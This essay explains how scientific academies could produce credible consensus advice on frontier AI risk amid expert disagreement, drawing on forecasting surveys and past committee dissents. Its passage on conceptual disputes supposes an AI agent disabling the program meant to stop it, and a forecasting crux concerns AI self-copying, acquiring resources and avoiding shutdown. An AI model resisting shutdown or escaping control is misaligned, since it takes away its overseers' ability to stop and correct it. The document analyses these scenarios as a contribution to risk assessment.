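# How scientific academies can give credible advice on frontier AI risk when experts disagree

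## What do scientific academies do, and what makes their advice credible?

A scientific academy is a society of scientists whose members elect new members, usually for the quality of their research. Many countries have one. Governments ask academies about questions that require technical expertise, such as the safety of a vaccine or the health effects of a pollutant. Academies are outside government and nobody has to follow their advice, so its effect depends on whether people believe it and find it useful.

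The main American adviser of this kind is the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine ("the Academies"), a private, nonprofit institution whose charter Abraham Lincoln signed in 1863. According to the Academies' *Purpose* page, it began as one academy and added engineering in 1964 and medicine in 1970. Federal agencies pay for most of its work. The Academies' *Our Study Process* reports that more than 6,000 experts serve unpaid on its committees each year.

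A scientific academy's best-known product is the consensus study. An appointed committee of experts agrees on the report's findings, and other experts review it before release. The front matter of the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) describes such a report as the whole institution's position on the question. That is a strong claim to make for a report on advanced AI, because leading researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is and companies hold much of the evidence. Whether a consensus study could justify the claim depends on the details of the procedure.

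### How a consensus study runs

Most requests for studies come from Congress, federal agencies or foundations, according to a booklet for new committee members that appears in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016). The National Research Council (NRC) is the Academies' operating arm. Its staff and the sponsor, who pays for the study, work out the statement of task, the written question the committee must answer. A committee of the NRC's governing board has to approve the question, work plan and budget. The board often changes the question and occasionally rejects a study because it is badly framed. Once the question and budget are final, the sponsor has no further control.

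Staff look for members only after the question is set, because the question determines which expertise and points of view the committee needs. A committee that finds its question inadequate can petition to change it. The board examines such petitions carefully, since a committee chosen for the original question may not have the right balance for a new one.

National Academies committees usually have about 10 to 20 members. The sponsor may suggest members but does not choose them. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, which the Academies publish for 20 days of comments, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* page. At their first meeting, the members discuss their financial interests and the balance of their views. Appointments become final after this discussion. With rare exceptions, the Academies bar people with a relevant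 conflict of interest, but they expect members to hold opinions and try to balance those opinions across the committee.

The committee then gathers evidence from published research, invited testimony and material that outsiders submit, because the Academies have no laboratories. Sessions with outside speakers are open to the public, with few exceptions, but the committee deliberates in private. The Academies publish a brief summary of each closed meeting, including who attended, and keep the drafts confidential. They say this confidentiality protects the committee from sponsors, politicians and interest groups. A member who still disagrees at the end has the right to publish a dissent, known as a minority statement.

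Next, a second group of experts reads the draft. The National Academies ask these reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the draft answers its question without going beyond it. Reviewers need not agree with the findings. The committee sees their comments without names attached and must respond to each, though it may reject them. One or two outside monitors then decide whether the responses are good enough. The institution can also add further checks. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* mentions that recommendations about budgets and statutes, and even titles and summaries, may need further review. The report then goes to the sponsor, who cannot suggest changes, and to the public. The National Academies publish the reviewers' names with the report but never release their comments. A study usually takes six months to two years.

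### What the law requires

Some of these practices are custom and some are law. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs the outside committees that advise US agencies. For an ordinary committee, the U.S. Code (2023) requires a federal official to call each meeting or approve it in advance, and to attend. The official may also adjourn the meeting. Meetings are normally open, and the public can normally inspect even drafts and working papers. A consensus study could hardly run with a government official in the room and its drafts on view. The National Academy of Sciences sought relief from the act, and in December 1997 Congress added Section 15, which gives the Academy its own rules. In 1998 GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the Academy's reasons for seeking relief.

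Section 15 works by restricting the agencies. An agency may not use advice from a committee that the Academy created under an agreement with an agency if any agency or federal official managed or controlled that committee. The Academy must also have done the following:

- published the names and short biographies of the people it appoints, and let the public comment, beforehand where practicable
- required appointees to declare relevant conflicts of interest, and made its best efforts to appoint nobody who has one, unless the conflict is unavoidable and the Academy discloses it
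- made its best efforts to ensure a fairly balanced membership and a report that reflects its own independent judgement
- announced its open meetings, opened the sessions where outsiders supply evidence, and made their written material available to the public
- published a summary of each closed meeting, with the members present, the topics and the materials they received
- published the final report and the names of the principal outside reviewers

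The public access file comes from the duty to disclose written material that outsiders give a committee. Anyone can ask for a list of this material and request copies, so a critic can check whether a company's submission reappeared in the findings.

The law leaves the Academy considerable discretion. "Fairly balanced" means balanced in the Academy's own opinion, and the statute sets no test for it. The duties of openness also don't apply to information that could be withheld under the Freedom of Information Act, including classified information and trade secrets. If the final report contains such information, the Academy must publish an abridged version. For a study of advanced AI, this exception could cover much of the evidence, because the most informative test results often belong to the companies that built the systems.

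### Other ways to organise advice

The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, is Britain's academy of sciences. It too advises through working groups of experts and has their reports reviewed, but it often chooses the subject itself rather than waiting for a ministry to commission a study. This helps when no department wants to raise a question, but it also means that nobody in government may be waiting for the report. Section 15 does not apply in Britain, so the Society largely decides how much of a study the public can see.

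Expert groups from SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies) review the evidence on a question for the European Commission, and a separate Group of Chief Scientific Advisors draws on the review to write recommendations. In the United States, a single committee commonly does both jobs. The European arrangement makes it easier to see where evidence stops and advice begins, though the reviewers still have to decide what counts as relevant.

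Intergovernmental panels involve governments in the procedure. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write the full assessment, and government delegates then approve its summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present. Governments find it hard to disown a text that their own delegates approved. But the approval process also lets them soften the text, which the American rules prevent a sponsor from doing.

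### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The usual way to compare such arrangements comes from the political scientist David Cash and colleagues. Their paper *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) argued that scientific advice is more likely to affect decisions when it is credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. It drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on communication in volcanic crises. A companion working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), defines the terms. Advice is credible to people who think it meets scientific and technical standards. It is relevant (their word is "salient") if it bears on a choice that someone faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate to people who think the process was unbiased and took fair account of their values and interests.

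Cash and colleagues build the idea from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official. The only difficulty is that the scientist may answer a question the official does not have. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official must also decide whom to believe. If there is a second official with different concerns, the two officials will argue over who framed the problem and whose options were considered. Advice on AI has all three difficulties.

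Each quality is a judgement by a particular audience, so a report can be credible to a ministry and not to the industry it concerns. Few readers can check the science themselves, so they rely on things like who took part, how the work was done and whether the institution has been right before. Cash and colleagues add that credibility is hard to establish where experts disagree, because opponents of a report's implications will publicise the disagreement. Readers also have no track record to go by on AI catastrophe, because they can't look back at earlier forecasts of such an event and see which institution was right.

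Failure on one count can be enough to make a report ineffective. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, answered questions that the parties to the biodiversity treaty were not asking, and they largely ignored it. The IPCC's founders took great care to make it credible, using peer review and vetting participants, but developing countries still objected that few of their scientists were involved.

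Improving one quality can also damage another. If officials help set the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Excluding officials removes that suspicion, but the scientists may then spend two years on the wrong problem. Inviting more interested parties makes the process fairer, but it can also make the question too vague to be useful to anyone.

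This trade-off can be avoided. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose the questions for a model of their shrinking aquifer, government and university scientists built it, and local intermediaries kept the two roles apart. The farmers got answers about pumping limits and crop changes, and peer review protected the science. In the late 1990s, several Texas water districts without such a link to scientists wanted to restrict pumping but lacked the information to persuade their constituents.

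These cases concern water, crops, weather and fish, where users learn within a few seasons whether the advice was good. Cash and colleagues say they have no formula for the right balance, so their framework is better treated as a list of ways advice can fail than as instructions for getting it right. Researchers have still applied it in other fields. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for example, uses it to study how the design of those committees affects their advice.

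The consensus study manages the trade-off by limiting when the sponsor is involved. The sponsor helps write the question, which makes the answer relevant, and then has to leave, which protects credibility. The public comment period, the open sessions and the effort at balance support legitimacy. Closed deliberation mainly harms legitimacy, since a critic who distrusts the committee cannot find out how it reached its conclusions.

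### What academies have published on AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Misalignment is one possible cause, but a misaligned system that its operators can still switch off is under control. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both refer to loss of control, but officials lack a shared, usable understanding of the term, according to *All Governances Papers*, an index of policy work by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A statement of task on loss of control would have to define it first.

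The National Academies have published a good deal on AI, nearly all of it on questions other than catastrophic risk. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) listed the institution's main contributions in September 2026. In 2024, a group of experts considered how researchers can use AI responsibly. Two consensus studies followed in 2025, one on the future of work and one on AI in the life sciences. The life sciences study comes closest to catastrophic risk because it deals with biosecurity, but it focuses on people who misuse AI tools. The newest item, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), was published in June 2026 with support from a private family fund. It is a rapid expert consultation, a short document that a few experts write faster than a consensus study. According to *AI Will Elevate Near-Term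 Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), its main message is that security must improve across society to meet the new threats. Kearney's list contains no consensus study of loss of control.

The longer catalogue on the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* page lists items closer to the subject, though none is a consensus study of loss of control. They include a 2022 commentary on human control of systems that contain AI, an October 2025 feature on safer machine learning in high-stakes settings, and an April 2026 event on securing AI systems.

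The projects that the Academies were setting up in September 2026 do not fill the gap either. The National Academies' *Consensus Studies* page lists one AI study, on AI agents in the Department of War's materials research. COSSA's *Call for Experts* (2026) sought members for a new standing committee on how AI affects research integrity, authorship and peer review. The New York Academy of Sciences held a webinar in June 2026 that covered alignment and controllability, according to *New Perspectives on the Societal Risks of AI* (Fetty, 2026), but a webinar produces no agreed findings. Bodies other than academies have gone further. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an expert statement, has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

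Part of the explanation may be that no sponsor has asked. The Academies' own principles could be another obstacle. The Academies refuse work "for which an evidence base is insufficient" and avoid projects that would require value judgements. Read strictly, these principles rule out much of what a government would want to know about AI catastrophe. The instructions to reviewers are more permissive. A report must acknowledge gaps in its evidence, but it may base conclusions on value judgements or the committee's collective opinion if it admits this and gives reasons. A great deal would therefore depend on the wording of the task. A request for the probability of losing control of AI by some date would probably be refused for insufficient evidence. A committee could more easily assess what tests of current systems have found, which safeguards have worked, and where and why experts disagree.

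## What do experts disagree about when they disagree on catastrophic AI risk?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research that led to modern AI. LeCun dismisses the danger of an AI catastrophe. Hinton puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI. Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

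All three know the research well, so a committee would have to explain the gap some other way. Experts can disagree about facts, concepts, how much to value precaution, and who bears the burden of proof. More research may settle questions of fact but not how much risk is acceptable.

### Four kinds of disagreement

The factual disputes are largely about how fast AI will improve and what that improvement will require. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. About 46% expected only a few actors, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that the two camps hold incompatible views of how the technology will develop. The first expects AI to keep improving reliably with more data and computing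 power, which would keep it expensive, while the second expects breakthroughs that make powerful models small and cheap.

Individual experts are also very unsure. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026 it asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning affordable AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert thought this 80% likely by 2100. If it does happen, the median forecast is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065.

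Experts can agree completely about what an AI system did and still disagree about which concepts describe it. Suppose an AI agent is told to finish a task and disables the program that was about to stop it. One researcher concludes that the agent has a goal and is protecting it, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Another sees a design fault, because the developers rewarded finishing tasks and never rewarded stopping. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, noticed this difficulty when they looked for events that might change people's minds. If people were told that an AI had resisted shutdown, someone who expects dangerous AI might imagine a system defying governments, while a sceptic might imagine an incident that met the definition only technically. Further tests could help, for instance by changing the agent's instructions to see whether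 it still resists, but the two researchers would first have to agree on what would count as a goal.

Some of the disagreement is about values, specifically how much people should give up to make a catastrophe less likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that governments jointly restrain the technology. In the same year, Ananya Karanam of University College London called for public debate to start from the everyday harms that most AI researchers mention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* had made a similar demand, and *Big bang, low bar* replied that a risk needs less evidence to deserve attention when the possible harm is vast. Agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe wouldn't end this argument, and people who estimate very different probabilities can favour the same policies. One participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues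 classed as a sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

Experts disagree about who should carry the burden of proof, which matters most when evidence is weak because the side that carries it then loses. Yudkowsky and Soares think the companies should carry it. They compare AI developers to physicists who set off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about the basic principles of their field, and they say such disagreement is a reason to stop. The comparison only works if AI systems are like bombs, which is part of what sceptics dispute. Sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues wanted the people raising the alarm to produce evidence rather than thought experiments.

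Physicists have had a similar argument about whether their own experiments could destroy the world. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) rejects the defence that an experiment is safe enough if the chance of disaster is provably small. It also argues that anyone who wants action on a tiny chance of an enormous loss should be able to put bounds on both the chance and the loss, and should check whether other far-fetched dangers would score as high.

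*Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the arguments that AI optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, which gives some idea of which disputes dominate in public. It finds that the two groups differ mainly over causes and predictions rather than morals. They also differ over what intelligence and control are. The method may undercount disputes about values, since guests arguing over whether a catastrophe will happen have little reason to explain how much they would give up to avoid it.

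### What the surveys found

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. The research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offering payment and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 responded, about 15% of those contacted.

Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who received this version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Other respondents, randomly assigned to two different versions, gave medians of 5% and 10%.

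Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey. He objected that many questions took the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many unworried researchers also declined, the survey exaggerates the field's concern. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, so enthusiasts for the topic can't have produced the result. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but if people who have barely considered a question give the same estimate as everyone else, the estimate may reflect little more than a feeling that the danger is real but unlikely. AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough guesses that justify a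 closer look.

Wording also made a large difference, even when two events sounded almost identical. Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and sorted the written answers by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment or control, while malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. These results need not contradict AI Impacts' findings, because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The survey is therefore weak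 evidence of how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people invited to the survey took part.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared forecasts by specialists in AI or other dangers with those of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) Results*. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither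 group's forecasts much, although the organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments.

The newest figures come from a LEAP survey in May and June 2026, which used the same threshold of a tenth of humanity and asked for separate forecasts for two scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert sees a 2% chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The median rises to 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A good part of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be disagreement about the speed of progress, which the next few years will help to resolve.

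In the same survey, superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. In explaining their forecasts, many forecasters focused on what would happen between a disaster of that size and a global one. Some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

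### Two months of structured argument

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the two sides had failed to persuade each other. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for this follow-up. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the concerned group, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, to put it above 10%.

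Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that left either fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy for at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31.

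The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%). Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited governments' growing interest in AI rather than anything they had heard from the sceptics. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the disagreement persisted, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

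The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on 33. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The change is small partly because a sceptic with a very low estimate can be open to persuasion and still expect to change it very little. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% today can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 1%, because otherwise today's estimate would already be higher.

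The two sides also wanted different evidence. Sceptics would respond most to new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's capabilities were weak cruxes, although they get much of the public attention.

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap to four questions:

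- how long AI will take to go far beyond human abilities in every area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would be hard even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The concerned group's median answer for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. However, the groups gave fairly similar chances of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% and 30% respectively. The concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived, while the sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

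The study's design limits what we can conclude from it. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats AI safety as a priority, paid for the project and recommended many of the concerned participants. Nearly all the superforecasters were sceptics, so the results can't separate the effect of being a forecaster from that of being a sceptic.

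### Who counts as an expert?

When Open Philanthropy first took up AI safety, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, as quoted in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, a study of how the foundation chose its causes. The four questions behind the gap in the follow-up study suggest he was right. Machine-learning researchers can say most about how AI systems acquire goals. But whether an AI could kill everyone depends partly on biology and weapons, and how society would respond is a question for political scientists and economists.

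Each group of experts has a typical weakness. Most machine-learning researchers have not studied catastrophe. Only about 10% of respondents to the 2023 survey said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Safety researchers have studied catastrophe, but people who think the danger is negligible seldom choose to work on preventing it. Superforecasters have proven records, but mostly on political questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how well that skill extends to forecasts for 2100. Social scientists understand institutions but may have to rely on others for predictions about the technology.

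The label "expert" can conceal such choices. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, so a headline about what "AI experts" think may largely reflect the views of people who study AI's effects. Self-selection can matter even more. Before a public event at Harvard on AI's existential risk, the audience's median estimate of that risk was about 50%, ten times the figure from the AI Impacts survey.

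### Choosing a committee

An academy would do better to choose committee members for what they know about the questions that separate sceptics from worried experts, and then check that their forecasts vary. If it instead appointed equal numbers from each side using the follow-up study's thresholds, below 1% and above 10%, it would exclude a researcher who gave the median answer of 5% in the AI Impacts survey. A forecast is an opinion rather than a conflict of interest, so members could disclose theirs when they discuss the committee's balance at the first meeting.

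Evidence can narrow disputes about what AI can do now or will do soon. In one LEAP survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A committee can look up the answer to a question like this, so it doesn't need to balance optimists against pessimists.

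Experts find it harder to agree on what such results mean. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, helped run a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters because people disagreed about the implications of AI that can do AI research. Committee members could make such disputes more manageable by writing down, before they see a test result, what they would conclude from each possible result. The same exercise would help when experts disagree about whether an agent that resists shutdown is pursuing a goal or malfunctioning.

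Experts disagree about how the world will look in 2100, how far to trust a long theoretical argument, how much precaution is worth and who carries the burden of proof. A committee can only describe these disagreements, not settle them. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that a single probability could mislead because most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than chance. It compares the problem to a die with some sides hidden. If one side certainly has a star and three hidden sides might, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six.

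A committee can still work out which policies each position would support. For example, the sceptic who wanted the same response to a 1% risk as to a 25% risk could have agreed with the other side about policy despite disagreeing about the forecast.

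## How have committees handled members who could not agree?

A committee that can describe a disagreement but not settle it still has to publish a report. The National Academies faced this problem in two large studies around 1980, one on low doses of radiation and one on the future of American energy. Both reports included signed objections from committee members, but the objections worked very differently.

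### Three curves for one risk

In 1976 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the Academies to update a 1972 report on how low doses of radiation affect people. The contract called for numerical estimates of the risk. The update was the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), usually known as BEIR III after the committee's name, Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiations.

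The committee knew a good deal about high doses, mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs and from British patients who had X-ray treatment for a disease of the spine. It had little reliable evidence on low doses, because any extra cancers they cause are hard to distinguish from the many that occur anyway. Members therefore had to extend the curve for high doses to low doses, and they disagreed about its shape.

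If one damaging event in a cell can start a cancer, the risk should be proportional to the dose, which gives a linear curve. If two events have to combine, the risk should rise with the square of the dose, which gives a quadratic curve, because two events rarely happen close together at low doses. A linear-quadratic curve adds the two effects.

Suppose everyone accepts that 100 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) would cause 1,000 extra cancer deaths in some population. Suppose also that the two effects in the linear-quadratic curve are equal at that dose. The curves then give these numbers of extra deaths:

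| Curve | Formula (D = dose in rads) | 100 rads | 10 rads | 1 rad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10D | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Linear-quadratic | 5D + 0.05D² | 1,000 | 55 | about 5 |
| Quadratic | 0.1D² | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

The curves agree at 100 rads and differ a hundredfold at 1 rad, so evidence from high doses alone may not show which curve is right.

The committee's real estimates had the same problem. In one, a million Americans each received a single dose of 10 rads, roughly what a person receives from natural sources in a century. About 163,800 of them would die of cancer even without the dose. The committee estimated that the dose would cause 95 to 276 more cancer deaths under the quadratic curve, 766 to 2,255 under the linear-quadratic curve, and 1,671 to 5,014 under the linear curve. Each estimate was a range because many survivors were still alive, and members had to assume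 how the survivors' risk would change with age. The committee acknowledged that its low-dose estimates depended more on the assumed curve than on the data.

### A report that its chairman would not endorse

The subcommittee on cancer voted in October 1977 to use the linear curve for every cancer except leukaemia. Edward Radford, who chaired both the subcommittee and the whole committee, later said that members never debated the choice in detail. The 1972 report had already used the linear curve, and the Academy's staff wanted the work finished in 1978. The Academy approved the draft in April 1979 and released it at a press conference in May.

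It then emerged that a significant number of members thought the cancer section misrepresented the range of opinion on the committee. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, stopped distribution and appointed seven members to rewrite the section. Peer review had not prevented the dispute, because reviewers can approve a text that many of its own authors reject. The National Academies now require all authors to approve a report's revised draft before release, which offers some protection.

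The new version, which appeared in July 1980, used the linear-quadratic curve for its preferred estimates and the linear and quadratic curves as upper and lower limits. In his covering letter, Handler wrote that the committee as a whole, whatever its members' preferences, agreed that the report treated each interpretation fairly. Nearly all the members could therefore accept a description of their dispute without agreeing on the answer. Handler also advised the EPA that it could use the linear estimates if society wanted to be cautious, or the linear-quadratic ones if society wanted the scientists' best judgement.

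Two members still refused to endorse the report. Radford wrote 28 pages defending the linear curve. He objected that the rewritten section took the shape of its curve from leukaemia and applied it to tumours that develop quite differently. He also complained that the subcommittee had not met since December 1978 and had never withdrawn its vote, and that few members had answered when the Academy asked by mail for comments on the new text.

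Harald Rossi of Columbia University dissented in the opposite direction. He argued that nobody could detect extra cancer deaths in Nagasaki at doses below about 300 rads, measured in air rather than inside the body. He favoured the quadratic curve and thought the most plausible risk from X-rays and gamma rays was lower than any estimate in the report. He also expected regulators to adopt the highest published figure for safety's sake.

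The published range, though wide, did not include every committee member's view. Rossi put the risk below the range, and Radford suspected that even the linear curve might understate it somewhat, because some people are unusually susceptible to cancer.

A third member, Edward Webster, accepted the main findings but published four pages of criticism, which two colleagues also signed. He had belonged to the group that rewrote the section. He thought the group had made an arbitrary adjustment that roughly tripled the preferred estimates for tumours other than leukaemia.

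Demand for the report led the Academies to issue a typescript edition before the typeset one was ready. Handler admitted the study's troubled history, but he defended the delay as better than giving "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists".

The Academies later moved away from the compromise curve that the 1980 committee preferred and closer to the view of its dissenting chairman. The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006), known as BEIR VII, used the linear no-threshold hypothesis, under which risk falls in proportion to dose and no dose is entirely safe. Calabrese and O'Connor still disputed the hypothesis in *Estimating Risk of Low Radiation Doses* (2014). Lying halfway between two dissents had not made the 1980 committee's position more likely to be right. But the 1980 report had also printed the linear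 estimates, so readers who trusted them could use them from the start.

Jan Beyea has since proposed a practical compromise. Analysts would calculate with the linear curve and include the rival hypotheses in the stated uncertainty for doses below 0.1 sievert (10 rads for X-rays).

### Thirty pages of individual objections

In April 1975 the head of the federal energy research agency asked for a comparison of conventional nuclear reactors with breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. According to the National Research Council's *Energy in transition 1985-2010*, the Council's governing body preferred a broader energy study that examined nuclear power alongside the alternatives, and the agency agreed. The Committee on Nuclear and Alternative Energy Systems (CONAES) had 16 members, and some 350 people contributed to its work. The study took four years, and the Council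 sent the report to the Secretary of Energy on 25 December 1979.

Members disagreed about how fast demand for energy would grow, whether coal was more dangerous than nuclear power, and whether the country needed breeder reactors soon. Harvey Brooks, the co-chairman, wrote most of the main text, according to *Energy in transition*, an article that summarised the study. Members then signed comments, each numbered to match a passage in the text. The National Research Council printed 30 pages of these comments as an appendix.

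The National Research Council's *Individual Statements by CONAES Members* shows members disagreeing with the report's main text in different directions. The main text called coal and nuclear fission the only readily available domestic sources that could reverse the decline in American energy production. John Holdren objected that this was a value judgement, since society might prefer paying more for renewable energy to accepting the dangers of coal and nuclear power. The main text also described coal as a good deal more harmful to health than nuclear power. Holdren thought the difference between the best estimates was small compared with the uncertainties, while Brooks and David Rose thought the report made coal look too safe.

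Two other members, Ludwig Lischer and Edward Gornowski, complained that the overview left out the case for building breeders promptly and didn't mention the planned Clinch River breeder, which they called the main reason for creating the committee. The Council had widened the question so much that little of the original one remained.

Holdren's comments also revealed that the committee had no consensus on whether higher prices or government policies would save more energy, which readers could not have learned from the main text. The committee's economic models could represent prices more easily than policies, so it used prices to represent both. The projections with the lowest energy use therefore assumed very high prices, and readers who didn't know that these prices also represented policies might have dismissed the projections as unrealistic.

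Kenneth Boulding accepted the report but wished it had emphasized the members' differences more and their agreement less. Brooks, its main author, signed his agreement with Boulding. This suggests that the committee was under strong pressure to find common wording, even though the main author wanted the report to show more disagreement.

The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held a hearing on the report in April 1980, with Brooks as the first witness. Three decades later, Reason's *How Green Is Your Crystal Ball?* judged its predictions harshly. The report had predicted severe strain on world oil supplies starting in the 1980s, but oil prices collapsed in the middle of that decade.

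One of the individual comments proved more accurate. Brooks wrote that the report might have underestimated natural gas from unconventional sources such as shale, which later became the main source of American gas. His comment shows that the main text left out a possibility that one of its authors took seriously, though a single success among dozens of comments doesn't show that dissenters forecast better than committees.

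The numbered comments were inconvenient to read because the overview was 74 pages long and the objections to it began more than 500 pages later. Radford and Rossi wrote essays that a reader could follow without constantly turning back to the main text, but this format made it harder to see which other parts of the report they accepted.

### The rules on dissent

All members of a National Academies committee have the right to dissent. A 2005 booklet that the EPA reprinted tells them to aim for consensus but not to weaken their conclusions substantially to reach it. It adds that explaining a disagreement may be more valuable than agreeing on very little. For studies of risk, the Academies also had separate internal guidance on handling minority opinions.

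BEIR III printed its dissents in 1980 without review. A notice said that they appeared exactly as written and that the Academies neither endorsed them nor took responsibility for them. The National Academies' current public guidelines require outside review of every product but do not mention minority statements. A new committee should therefore ask at its first meeting whether reviewers will see any dissent and whether the majority may reply to it.

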